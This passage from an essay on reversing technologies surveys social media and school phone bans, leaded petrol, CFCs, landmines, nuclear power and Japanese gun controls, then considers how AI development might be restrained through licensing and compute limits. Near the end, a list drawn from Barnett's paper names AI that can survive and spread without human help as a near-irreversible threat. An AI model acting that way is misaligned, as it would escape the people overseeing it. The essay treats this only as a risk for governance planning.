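Companies that sell age checks read the study differently. The AVP Association's *BMJ publishes research confirming age assurance is not being deployed in Australia* argues that platforms had barely introduced the checks, so the study could not test whether an enforced age limit works. The association has an interest in this conclusion, but the official survey supports it. Barnes and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the under-16s with their own accounts had encountered an age check, and the most common kind only asked for their age.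 The regulator had told platforms beforehand that asking was not enough.

A third study, *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026), examined whether teenagers would stay off social media if getting back on took some effort. It found that about 25 per cent of 14- and 15-year-olds were complying with the ban four months after it began. Teenagers said they would want two-thirds of their peers to comply before they did. They also considered those who stayed off less popular.

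BFI's *Why Bans Fail* (2026), a University of Chicago summary of the study's first version, explains why this could make a ban unravel. Suppose 27 of 100 teenagers in a school year stay off social media. Seven of them would do so only if more of the others did, so they return. Two of the remaining 20 then find themselves too isolated and return as well. The decline stops when everyone still off is content with how many others are off too, which in this invented example happens at 18. The researchers estimated from teenagers' answers that the stable level was also about 18 per cent.

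In a follow-up survey two months later, adherence had fallen to about 5 per cent. The fall was in the predicted direction, but adherence was well below the predicted level, so another factor was probably involved. Teenagers may have learned that nobody was checking. Official figures are also slight evidence against the theory, because after three months fewer children believed that everyone their age was on social media, which should have made leaving easier.

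The figure of 25 per cent may itself be too high. In the first version, 63.8 per cent of 14- and 15-year-olds had used a banned platform in the past week, compared with 87.1 per cent of Australians aged 16 to 18. The younger group's use was about 27 per cent lower, which is the summary's figure for compliance. But 68.3 per cent of 15-year-olds used the platforms, compared with 57.1 per cent of 14-year-olds, although the ban applied to both. So some of the gap between the under-16s and the older group would surely exist without any law.

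Nobody has yet found much effect on wellbeing. Most children in the official survey reported little or no change in their mood, offline activities or problems with screens, and 65 per cent thought the ban had made no difference to them. Most were still using the platforms, so the survey provides almost no evidence about what leaving would do. An unwelcome side effect was that, among children who used social media, the share whose parents did not know about it rose from 23 to 33 per cent. *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (Nansen, Sandberg and Bliss, 2026), which drew on focus groups with 15 young people, found that most saw the ban as unfair and ineffective, and that they worked out how to evade it as they ran into the platforms' checks.

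#### Tougher enforcement and imitators

At the end of January 2026, Australia's regulator surveyed 898 parents and found that about seven in ten children who had used Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok still had an account, Shepp News reported. In March it opened investigations into those four platforms and YouTube, and in June the government announced that it would double the maximum fine to A$99 million, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). The original maximum was about US$35 million, roughly Meta's revenue for two hours. Reddit challenged the law in the country's highest court, arguing that it limits political expression.

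By December the minister in charge was saying that tougher penalties had forced companies to lock out more teenagers, and she threatened stricter rules if they were needed (Reuters, *Australia says strong-arming social media firms is starting to work*, 2026). Her claim about the penalties may be right, but the published surveys date from the first half of the year, and the evidence since then is mostly companies' counts of removed accounts. The follow-up that Barnes and colleagues planned for December 2026 should be a better test.

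Other governments acted before the results of Australia's ban were known. Smalley (2026) reported in *Under pressure from Australia, Meta says it has removed 1.5 million under-16* that dozens of countries and the European Union have adopted similar bans or are preparing them. France's National Assembly has voted for an age limit of 15. Britain plans a ban for 2027, according to The Conversation's *Is Australia's social media ban for under 16s working?* (2026), and GMX reported that a British minister said it will require "highly effective" age checks instead of reasonable steps. That change addresses the best-documented fault in Australia's ban. It would also require many adults to prove their age, which Australia's platforms have mostly not asked them to do so far.

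### Why TikTok vanished in India but not from Australian teenagers' phones

India and Australia both relied on platforms to enforce their rules. TikTok only had to know which country a user was in to comply with India's ban, but Australia's age limit requires it to tell a 15-year-old from a 17-year-old, which the cheapest methods can't do reliably. Under Australia's rule, unlike India's, a company can also profit from one kind of mistake, because a child it takes for an adult remains a customer.

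India's ban also removed all TikTok users at once, so a teenager who got round it would have found few of her friends there. In Australia, a teenager who obeys the law leaves platforms that most of her friends still use. Australian children also had poorer substitutes, because the law covered nearly all the large platforms, while Indians who lost TikTok could do the same thing on another app within weeks. Having close substitutes makes a narrow ban easier to keep, but it also means the ban changes people's habits less.

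Electricity in China and OpenAI in Italy fall between these. Power companies could find a large mine but not a thousand small ones, much as Sweden's Data Inspection Board could find a mainframe but not every office computer. OpenAI could block visitors overnight if they connected openly from Italy, but it had little reason to look for those who disguised their location. Italy's ban was also short enough that people may not have bothered to find permanent alternatives.

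### Phones and textbooks in schools

Schools can enforce limits on phones in a way that national governments cannot, because a teacher can see a phone and take it away. UNESCO, the United Nations' education agency, counted 79 education systems with some national ban on phones in schools by the end of 2024. These bans apply only at school, so pupils still own their phones and may use them as soon as they leave.

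In most studies, school phone bans have little or no effect on marks. *Ill Communication* (2016), by Louis-Philippe Beland and Richard Murphy, compared schools in four English cities before and after they banned phones. Test scores rose slightly on average, by about 6 per cent of a standard deviation. The rise was 14 per cent of a standard deviation among the weakest pupils, and there was no effect on the strongest. When Dany Kessel and colleagues repeated the study in Sweden in 2020, they found no effect and could rule out even small gains. Swedish pupils may have had different phone habits, or their schools may have enforced the rules less strictly.

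Newer studies are also mixed. In Norway, Sara Abrahamsson found that bullying fell after bans, and that girls got better marks and made fewer visits to psychological specialists. In a Florida school district, David Figlio and Umut Özek found that suspensions rose in the first year of a ban, as staff punished pupils who broke it, and that test scores improved slightly in the second.

The clearest evidence of displacement comes from a 2025 study by Victoria Goodyear and colleagues, which compared 30 English secondary schools with strict and lenient phone rules. Pupils at the strict schools spent about 40 minutes less on their phones during the school day, but their total phone time was not detectably lower, apparently because they made up the time at home. Their mental wellbeing was no different either. On this evidence, schools can do little about teenagers' total phone time, though a ban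 could still be worthwhile for quieter lessons. The study only compared existing schools, and those that chose strict rules may have had worse problems to begin with.

Sweden is restricting phones in schools and has also begun to return to printed textbooks, after years in which many schools replaced them with laptops and tablets. In 2023 the education minister, Lotta Edholm, rejected a new national plan for digital education and set aside 685 million kronor that year for books. Since July 2024 the law has expressly given pupils a right to textbooks. The government also dropped the requirement that preschools use digital tools. In 2025 it announced that compulsory schools would have to collect pupils' phones for the whole day from the autumn of 2026.

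Edholm's main evidence was that Sweden's average score on an international reading test for ten-year-olds fell from 555 in 2016 to 544 in 2021. Screens are only one possible cause. The pandemic began between the two tests, many other countries' results fell too, and the share of pupils who spoke another language at home had been growing. Experiments on reading itself provide better support for paper. Pablo Delgado and colleagues combined 54 studies in 2018 and found that people understood texts slightly better on paper than on a screen, especially when they read for information under time pressure.

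The textbook policy relies on funding and curricula and forbids very little. Schools can keep their laptops, and older pupils still do much of their work on them. Nobody has shown yet that the new books have reduced screen time or improved reading, and it will be hard to separate their effect from that of the phone ban. The state has also been moving the national tests onto computers, which works against the policy because pupils need to practise on the machines they will be tested on.

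## Leaded petrol, CFCs, landmines and other tools given up by law

The largest lasting reversals have involved chemicals rather than computers. In the 1970s almost all the world's petrol contained lead, but since July 2021 no country has let filling stations sell leaded petrol to drivers. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans, have gone out of use almost as completely. Attempts to give up landmines and nuclear power have had much less consistent results, and the best-known story of a whole country giving up its guns is mostly wrong.

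### Leaded petrol

In December 1921, chemists at a General Motors laboratory in Ohio found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped an engine from "knocking", a violent shaking that cheap petrol caused. Workers in the factories that made the additive soon began to die. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) counts eleven early deaths in three American states. The industry kept selling the additive, and its use grew for fifty years.

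The catalytic converter, a device that cleans exhaust, did much to end the use of leaded petrol. A single tankful of leaded petrol can ruin a converter, and most new American cars had one from the 1975 model year, so filling stations had to offer unleaded petrol. The market for leaded petrol then shrank as people scrapped their old cars. Car makers also narrowed the filler pipe so that the nozzle for leaded petrol wouldn't fit. But leaded petrol was cheaper, and American surveys in the early 1980s found that owners had put it into more than a tenth of the cars with converters.

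Better evidence of harm came at about the same time. In 1979 the paediatrician Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their teeth had lower IQ scores and more behavioural problems. American regulators cut the amount of lead allowed in petrol in stages, and for several years refineries that used less than the limit could sell their unused allowance to others. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters, mainly because of the cuts to lead in petrol, though lead in food cans and paint was falling too.

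The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles only in 1996 and the European Union in 2000, so UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) is too early in stating that most rich countries had banned it by the 1980s. In 2002 it was still on sale in 117 countries. *Finally, the end of leaded gas* (Lobet, 2021) describes the partnership of 73 governments, companies and campaign groups that UNEP started that year. Its members included both oil companies and environmentalists. The partnership paid for blood tests on children in Ghana and Kenya, published a study to refute the belief that unleaded petrol damages engines, and helped refineries convert. If a refinery refused, the partnership urged the government to import unleaded petrol.

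All of sub-Saharan Africa had switched to unleaded petrol by 2006, but the remaining countries took another 15 years. Innospec, the last company making the lead additive, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it. Algeria's state oil company stopped making leaded petrol in 2020 and spent ten months cleaning its tanks and pipes before the last sales ended in July 2021.

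The phase-out of leaded petrol in road vehicles meets all four conditions for a reversal. The case for the second is the weakest, because drivers got a fuel that worked just as well in nearly every car. The additive's makers and some refineries lost the most. Many small propeller aircraft still burn leaded fuel because engineers have struggled to find a replacement that is safe in every engine. American regulators hope to end its use by 2030.

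### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

CFCs don't burn and are barely toxic, which made them useful for cooling, blowing foam, cleaning electronics and propelling hairspray. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Sweden and the United States banned most CFC spray cans a few years later. In September 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed on a treaty to cut production and use worldwide.

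When countries signed the Montreal Protocol, British scientists had already reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, in 1985, but nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused it. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, therefore slightly overstates the uncertainty by stressing that the problem was still theoretical. The treaty at first required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. As the evidence grew, its members agreed to a complete phase-out, by 1996 for rich countries and 2010 for developing ones. They could do this quickly because a two-thirds vote to tighten an existing limit bound every member six months later, without new ratification.

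The world made about 1.1 million tonnes of CFCs a year in the mid-1980s. Seidel, Ye and Andersen (2015), in *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol*, count 22 countries with CFC factories in 1986, but plants in rich countries made about 95 per cent of the total. The American company DuPont made nearly a quarter.

This concentration made the rules easy to enforce. The United States gave tradable permits to the few companies that produced or imported CFCs. According to Resources' *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, officials estimated that regulating each use of the chemicals separately would take 32 staff, whereas the permits needed four. Sweden, by contrast, required permits from everyone who kept a register rather than from the makers of computers.

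#### Substitutes and the companies that sold them

In 1987, nobody could buy a good replacement for most CFCs. The Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* reported that a DuPont spokeswoman said there was no need to cut CFCs, and that alternatives were five to seven years away and would cost two to five times as much. Other forecasts went as high as eight times the price of CFCs. Yet DuPont and its British rival ICI opened the first commercial plants for the main refrigerant substitute, HFC-134a, in 1990. By 2015, HFC-134a cost slightly more than twice as much as CFCs had in the 1980s, after adjusting for inflation.

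A panel of experts concluded in 1988 that the biggest obstacle to new substitutes was the lack of global controls on CFCs. Companies had little reason to build factories for an expensive chemical while the cheap one remained legal, so a ban may bring about a substitute that looked unavailable beforehand. But the companies had been researching alternatives since the 1970s and knew roughly which chemicals would work, and legislators can't count on such research in every case.

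New chemicals were only part of the solution. According to Seidel and colleagues, recycling, preventing leaks and switching to quite different methods replaced up to 85 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances.

The big CFC producers' interests changed. American companies first supported international rules because they expected strict rules at home anyway and didn't want foreign competitors to escape them. GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, an article from a Swiss science foundation, adds that producers in countries such as India and China were taking a growing share of the CFC market. A ban would hurt them more than the Western companies, which already knew how to make the replacements. In March 1988, six months after its spokeswoman had argued against cuts, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

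#### Outsiders, payments and trade

Countries outside the treaty could have taken over the CFC business that members gave up. To prevent this, members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Countries that stayed out therefore lost customers and, unless they made their own CFCs, lost their supply.

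The negotiators also had to decide what to limit. American diplomats recall in an oral history from ADST, an association that records diplomats' memories, that the Europeans wanted to limit only production. Europe exported about 40 per cent of what it made. A region that makes 100 tonnes, uses 60 and exports 40 could meet a 40 per cent production cut by ending its exports, which would cut off its foreign customers without reducing supply at home. The treaty avoided this by limiting consumption too, defined as production plus imports minus exports.

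Developing countries received money as well as extra time. A fund set up in 1990 paid the additional cost of complying, including $150 million to close China's CFC production and $82 million to close India's. China spent $17 million of its share on a factory for HFC-134a. The treaty grew from 46 countries to universal membership in 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. The trade rules and the payments helped, but they may not have been decisive for the largest users. American officials' estimates implied that cutting CFCs would prevent enough skin cancers to be worthwhile for the United States even if no other country joined.

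#### How scientists caught the cheating

Smugglers brought CFCs into rich countries in the 1990s, when factories in developing countries could still make them legally. A more serious violation began after 2010, when production was supposed to have ended everywhere. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, an atmospheric scientist at the US agency NOAA, reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had been rising since 2012. In 2014–2016 they were more than 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, above their earlier average, according to NOAA's article *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*.

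Scientists discovered this by measuring the air, without inspecting a factory. At remote stations, the amount of CFC-11 was falling more slowly than it should have been. The difference between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which suggested a new source in the north, where most industry is. In Hawaii, air rich in CFC-11 also contained other industrial gases from eastern Asia. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used stations closer to the source to attribute at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Several Chinese foam makers told campaigners that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper.

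China stepped up its inspections, and worldwide CFC-11 emissions fell by 26 per cent from 2018 to 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) point out in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* that the fall came before the pandemic, so the pandemic's economic slump can't explain it. The inspectors had found far less illegal production than the measurements implied, and nobody has located all the other sources.

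The total damage will also be larger than that from the emissions so far, because foam releases its gas over decades. Montzka and colleagues estimate that unreported production averaged 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018. That is about 2 to 9 per cent of the world's CFC production in the mid-1980s, enough to matter but far below the old level. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, find no similar revival of another major CFC.

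By November 2026 the members of the Montreal Protocol had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. At their meeting that month they agreed on $695 million for developing countries over three years. They did not agree on new measures against illegal trade or on how to run more measuring stations in regions that have few. Without enough stations, scientists may detect the next violation but be unable to trace its source.

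The Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as ingredients for other chemicals, because the negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) projects 3.6 per cent. That could delay the ozone layer's recovery by 6 to 11 years, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*. The HFCs that replaced CFCs don't harm ozone but do warm the planet, though HFC-134a does so only about an eighth as much as the CFC it replaced. The treaty has covered HFCs since 2016.

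CFCs therefore meet all four conditions more clearly than leaded petrol does, because manufacturers had to redesign many products to do without them. People kept their refrigerators, though, and the world gave up only one way of making them.

### Countries that took back landmines

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to use, make, store or trade antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them. More than 160 countries joined, and they have destroyed over 55 million stored mines. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined, but legal exports nearly stopped even from countries outside the treaty. Recorded casualties from mines and other abandoned explosives fell from roughly 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, before new wars pushed them above 6,000 in 2024.

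No country left the Mine Ban Treaty until Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine made Russia's neighbours reconsider. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although a member that gives notice of withdrawal while at war remains bound until the war ends. Finland and Lithuania also planned to resume producing mines.

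The five governments argued that they couldn't give up a weapon that Russia was using on a huge scale. The Red Cross had concluded in 1996 that antipersonnel mines had little military value, because armies can breach minefields and the mines often injure civilians and the soldiers of the side that laid them. Russian minefields slowed Ukraine's offensive in 2023, which made that conclusion harder to defend. But those fields also contained many anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows, and this weakens the case for leaving. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay in the treaty.

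Most member countries have continued to do without mines, but many of them had no enemy likely to invade. In the five that left, the ban failed the fourth condition as soon as they thought they might need mines. They had destroyed their stockpiles but still knew how to build mines, which are simple devices.

### Nuclear power, closed and reopened

Countries have tried to give up nuclear power in different ways, and several have changed their minds. In the United States, stricter regulation mostly stopped its growth. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* reports that the government predicted in 1973 that reactors would supply 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000, but the share has stayed at about 20 per cent since the late 1980s. Existing plants kept running, so the United States restricted nuclear power without giving it up.

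Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in 1980, and parliament then decided to close every reactor by 2010. Only two of the twelve had closed by then, and that year parliament voted to allow new ones at the existing sites. Owners shut four more over the next decade, largely because they were losing money. In 2025 parliament approved state loans and price guarantees for new reactors. As with the Data Act, politicians had promised to control a technology that became harder to give up while they waited.

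Japan cut its use of nuclear power further, but for a shorter time. Its 54 reactors produced more than a quarter of its electricity before the Fukushima accident in March 2011. By September 2013 all of them had stopped, and Japan burned imported gas and coal instead. The first reactor restarted in August 2015, and by 2025 fourteen were back in service.

Germany's nuclear phase-out is the strongest example of a reversal. The country had 17 reactors in early 2011, closed eight of them soon after Fukushima, and shut the last three on 15 April 2023. The reactors were still useful to their owners, who received €2.4 billion in compensation. In the first years, coal and gas plants and imported electricity made up for much of the lost output, so the decision reduced the risk of a rare accident but added air pollution that was certain to shorten lives. It is too early to apply the five- or ten-year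 test. But dismantling the plants makes a return to nuclear power expensive, and a future government would probably have to build new reactors.

Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law in 2025, a year after the world's reactors produced a record amount of electricity. Only a few of these governments treated their first decision as final, perhaps because they still needed electricity and each substitute had serious drawbacks.

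### Did Japan give up the gun?

The Tokugawa gun ban, which Maas discusses in a Verfassungsblog essay, became famous through *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, an American professor of English. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and local smiths quickly learned to make them. Perrin believed that by the end of the century Japan had more guns than any European country. The shoguns then confined gunmaking to a few places, required official permission for each order, and ordered fewer and fewer guns, and warriors went back to the sword. Perrin hoped the example would encourage people who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons.

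Even in this version there was no general ban. The shoguns required prior approval, which was easier to enforce because there were few skilled gunsmiths. But later historians have shown that guns never disappeared. In a 2009 article on firearms in Tokugawa Japan, David Howell describes a countryside full of guns. Farmers used them to drive boar and deer away from their crops, and officials registered and licensed them much as they might any other dangerous farm tool. The Japanese historian Tsukamoto Manabu had already argued that villagers probably owned more guns than the samurai. Lords also kept companies of gunners and taught gunnery throughout the period.

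The use of guns in battle did fall sharply, mainly because there were hardly any battles after a rebellion in 1637–38. The controls probably made revolts less deadly, and Perrin might argue that they helped to keep the peace, but swords were not being used in battle either. Japanese lords began buying and making modern guns within a few years of American warships arriving in 1853. The case is therefore a restriction on who could own a gun and for what purpose. It does not meet the first part of the definition of a reversal, because nobody has demonstrated a lasting fall in overall use.

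### What the lasting phase-outs had in common

Several conditions made leaded petrol and CFCs easier to phase out. Scientists could measure the harm, a few producers made most of the supply, and affordable substitutes existed or soon appeared. Neither product mattered much to armies, and countries gained something by complying. Because both products met nearly all these conditions, comparing them doesn't show which were essential, and cases that lacked one are more informative.

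For fifty years leaded petrol itself lacked *measurable harm*, because hardly anyone had measured what its exhaust did to the public. Doctors knew by 1924 that the additive could kill factory workers, but sales grew. A phase-out can begin without such measurement, as when Germany closed its reactors mainly out of fear of an accident, but measurement seems to matter more for keeping a phase-out going. The CFC-11 violation was discovered because the gas mixes into air that anyone can sample. Inspectors have no comparable way to detect an illegal personal register from outside.

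Landmines do not meet the condition of *few producers*. An armed group can build one from fertiliser and a pressure plate, and improvised mines now cause many of the casualties in several wars, regardless of the treaties governments have signed. Having few producers helps only as long as it is hard to start making the product. Small factories could make CFCs, which is why some CFCs could return to the market in secret.

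The Montreal Protocol is a good test of whether an *affordable substitute* matters, because it also covered chemicals that were harder to replace than CFCs. Rich countries were supposed to stop using methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil, by 2005, but American strawberry growers found the alternatives inadequate and kept getting exemptions for more than a decade. Aircraft still carry a fire-extinguishing gas called halon 1301, and its continued use was on the agenda again in July 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The treaty, trade rules and monitoring were the same as for CFCs, so the lack of an adequate substitute is a likely reason these chemicals stayed in use. Dutch voters did have a substitute, and could go back to paper ballots within weeks.

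The condition of *low military value* did not hold for the five countries leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, at least in their own judgement. Like Japan's lords after 1853, they rearmed when they faced an enemy who had not given up the weapon. Norway's decision to stay in the treaty suggests that this pressure is strong but can be resisted.

*Gains for those who comply* varied between these cases. A country that removed lead from its petrol protected its own children whatever its neighbours did, so no treaty was necessary. Giving up CFCs benefited the whole world, and the trade rules and payments gave reluctant countries an additional reason to join. The Mine Ban Treaty offered help with clearing mines but no protection against a neighbour that kept them. A country can also give something up at its own expense, as Germany did, but later governments then have a continuing reason to reconsider.

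DeSombre notes that CFCs were also easier to phase out because they were specific chemicals with a limited range of uses. Lead had one use in petrol, and refineries could achieve the same effect in other ways. CFCs had perhaps half a dozen uses, and engineers replaced them in one use at a time. Guns in Japan had two main uses, and farmers kept using them when soldiers' use declined. A computer has indefinitely many uses, so no substitute can do everything it does, and a machine can still perform a use that has been banned. The Dutch could scrap their voting machines because officials used these computers for only one task, although campaigners had programmed one to play chess.

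## What the record implies for controlling AI

Sceptics about controlling AI often argue from history, roughly as follows:

1. No society has reversed an information technology that was already in wide use.
2. AI is an information technology in wide use.
3. So no society can reverse AI.

The first premise is false as stated. Almost every Dutch voter used a voting machine before the country went back to paper, and about 200 million Indians used TikTok before their government banned it. But a voting machine does only one job, and Indians who lost TikTok soon had similar apps. A sceptic could claim instead that no society has taken back an information technology with many uses, such as the database or the personal computer. None of the cases contradicts this, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because governments have hardly ever tried to take one back. Sweden's parliament wanted to restrict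 personal registers, not to get rid of them. With so few attempts, we can't tell from the record how often a determined one would fail, though some governments may not have tried because they expected to fail.

The second premise treats AI as a single thing. Chatbots are in wide use. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. But a system more powerful than today's has no customers yet, and only a few companies could build one. Preventing it would be non-development, as with human cloning, and would take nothing away from users. The conclusion also covers only reversal, while many people who want to control AI would accept a restriction instead.

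A narrower argument still holds. A government probably can't make people give up a technology that has many uses, many users and no good substitute. This applies well to the everyday use of AI but hardly at all to the training of new systems.

### Arguing from past restraint

The phase-outs of CFCs and leaded petrol show that societies can hold back valuable but dangerous technologies. Optimists infer that societies can also hold back AI, which is both valuable and dangerous. But danger alone did not end the use of CFCs and leaded petrol. Those phase-outs also relied on measurable harm, few producers and affordable substitutes, and AI may lack some of these. Even if the argument works, it shows only that restraint is possible, not that it is likely.

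Maas, who collected many of the cases of restraint, concedes much of this in his Verfassungsblog essay. He suggests that a technology was easier to abandon when its development was long, uncertain and earned no money along the way, when a single institution was in charge, or when the public disliked the idea. He finds these features weaker or absent in AI. The nuclear-powered aircraft was still a distant prospect when it was cancelled, whereas an AI company can sell each model while it works on the next.

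AI Impacts is more hopeful. In an essay, it imagines telling someone in 1978 that the United States would not start and finish another nuclear power station until 2023. It admits that this is slightly unfair, because builders finished some plants they had already begun. Regulation made new plants uneconomical while the rest of society carried on, whereas the listener might have expected a war or a police state. The essay replies to critics such as the AI researcher Nora Belrose, who fears that the global government needed to enforce a long ban on AI could lead to permanent tyranny. According to the essay, a few cities produce most of the innovation in any industry, and if regulation crushes such a cluster, it seldom re-forms abroad, so stopping an invention is much easier than stopping other countries from copying it afterwards.

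This distinction is useful, but AI already has strong clusters in two rival countries, the United States and China. The essay also acknowledges that researchers can work on AI remotely and send a finished system anywhere as software, neither of which is possible with a reactor. Most of its evidence comes from pauses of about 50 years. A pause that long would be enough for a government that wants time to make AI safer, but these cases provide little evidence about a permanent ban.

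### Four possible targets

How well a government can control AI depends on which part it targets. The table compares four targets, including *open-weight models*, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run them.

| Target | Who would need approval | What could replace it | Can people copy it? | Who gains by defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
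| Everyday use | Hundreds of millions of users | Another AI service; nothing else does every task | They can switch services or run an open-weight model | Almost every user, a little |
| Particular applications | A few agencies or thousands of firms | Often the method people used before | Often easy to rebuild from a general model | Firms that save money or win customers |
| Published open-weight models | The publisher beforehand, every holder of a copy afterwards | Online services or newer models | Yes, perfectly and cheaply | Anyone who keeps a copy |
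| Training more powerful systems | A few developers | Existing models | Not the training, but the finished model | A company or country that wants to lead |

A government could probably remove one chatbot from everyday use, since the provider can block a whole country, as OpenAI briefly did in Italy. Removing all of them would be much harder. A student or programmer who secretly kept using one would have an advantage over those who obeyed the ban, which would give others a reason to evade it too. TikTok, by contrast, became less attractive as other people left.

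Particular applications have the best record of reversal, especially when a public body runs them. Australia could stop Robodebt's automatic averaging because one agency controlled it and could go back to checking people's incomes properly. The European Union is now trying to reverse a private application, "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) announced a ban on them. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), that ban and another on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material both apply from 2 December 2026. App stores and payment companies can make such services hard to find, which should deter casual users, but they can't stop someone who runs an open-weight image model at home.

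An open-weight model has a single control point until its developer publishes it, and practically none afterwards. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that the largest such models take up about one terabyte, so a copy fits on one ordinary disk, whereas the British government shredded about 500 disks to destroy its identity register. American orders to delete models work only against a company that the regulator can name. People do replace old open-weight models when better ones come out, but anyone who has kept a copy can still use it.

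Training is different because it takes so much equipment. Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. A handful of factories make nearly all the best chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. This makes training the easiest of the four targets to find, but it may also be the one governments are least willing to give up, because they believe that military and economic power depend on it.

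### Permits for developers instead of users

A Swedish-style system for AI would require each user to apply for each purpose. If a country had five million users and an official needed 20 minutes to process a simple form, one application from each user would occupy more than 1,000 officials for a year, and ten from each would occupy more than 10,000. Most of the forms would be useless, because people seldom know in advance what they will ask a chatbot. Sweden's Data Inspection Board had the same problem with Jacob Palme's bulletin board, where it had to approve messages that nobody had written yet.

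By contrast, if the developers of the largest models needed approval, and 30 companies each applied three times a year, an authority with 200 staff could spend more than two years of an official's work on each application. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate why a permit system that failed for register owners might work for developers. The American permits for CFC producers and importers worked the same way.

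One objection is that the small number of applicants will grow, as it did in Sweden when computers became small and cheap. Better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates of this reduction that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The table applies these rates to a model that needs 100,000 chips today, assuming each rate stays constant and the chips don't improve.

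| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Years until 100 chips are enough | Years until one chip is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| Sixtyfold | 1.7 | 2.8 |

Neither rate has to continue. AI Impacts expects progress in training methods to slow sharply if a long pause sends money and talent to other industries. But even at the slower rate, in less than a decade a small company would be able to train models as powerful as today's best, and faster chips would make that possible sooner.

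If a regulator requires approval for training runs above a fixed amount of computing power, more companies will become able to afford such runs, while runs below the threshold will produce ever more capable models. Lowering the threshold would catch those models but add applicants, while raising it would keep applicants few but let through systems that once needed approval. Sweden in effect raised its threshold in 1982, when it exempted many less sensitive registers from permits. This did little harm, because a customer list doesn't become more dangerous when computers get cheaper. Raising the threshold for AI could be more harmful, because a model that can help someone make a weapon is no safer when a small company can train it.

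The comparison with Sweden is incomplete because the most advanced models have remained expensive, even as older ones became cheap to reproduce. As long as that continues, licensing could cover the newest systems. This would give society some years to prepare before the same abilities spread, for example by fixing weak software or improving checks on people who order dangerous biological materials. Licensing is therefore worth considering as a way to delay that spread, though it would not provide lasting control.

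### How the option to restrain AI could disappear

*The Closing Window* considers what would have to stay true for governments to be able to stop the development of advanced AI if they later decided they must. Its author, Peter Barnett, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction.

The paper starts from a proposed international agreement. Countries would forbid AI training that uses more than a certain amount of computing power, move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research into ways of training powerful models with fewer or more scattered chips. Inspectors would check that each country complied. People could go on using existing models, which would make the agreement cheaper and easier to accept.

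Barnett then lists 15 ways in which such an agreement could become unworkable, and rates how hard each would be to undo. Four of them count as reversible, including lobbying by AI companies and countries' refusal to allow inspections. Six are difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to places where nobody can track them, or society's growing dependence on AI. The remaining five are almost impossible to reverse:

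- continued progress in training methods
- a new kind of AI that needs far less computing power
- the development of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
- the release of AI that can survive and spread without human help

Merely developing a dangerous model is on the last list because its deletion would be hard to prove. Training a large model ordinarily involves many copies on different machines, as well as saved versions from earlier stages, and a government that deleted them all could hardly show a rival that none remained. The certificates for Britain's shredded disks had a similar weakness, even though nobody in that case had much reason to lie. Once such a model existed, other countries would want to monitor every group of chips that could run it, including very small ones.

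China's ban on Bitcoin mining offers some evidence on another of the 15, distributed training, in which developers spread the work over many small sites. Many miners kept operating by spreading out their machines. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the traffic from distributed training, but Chinese officials searched for miners in much the same way without ending mining. Training is harder to spread out because it needs much more communication between machines than mining does, but researchers are working to reduce that need.

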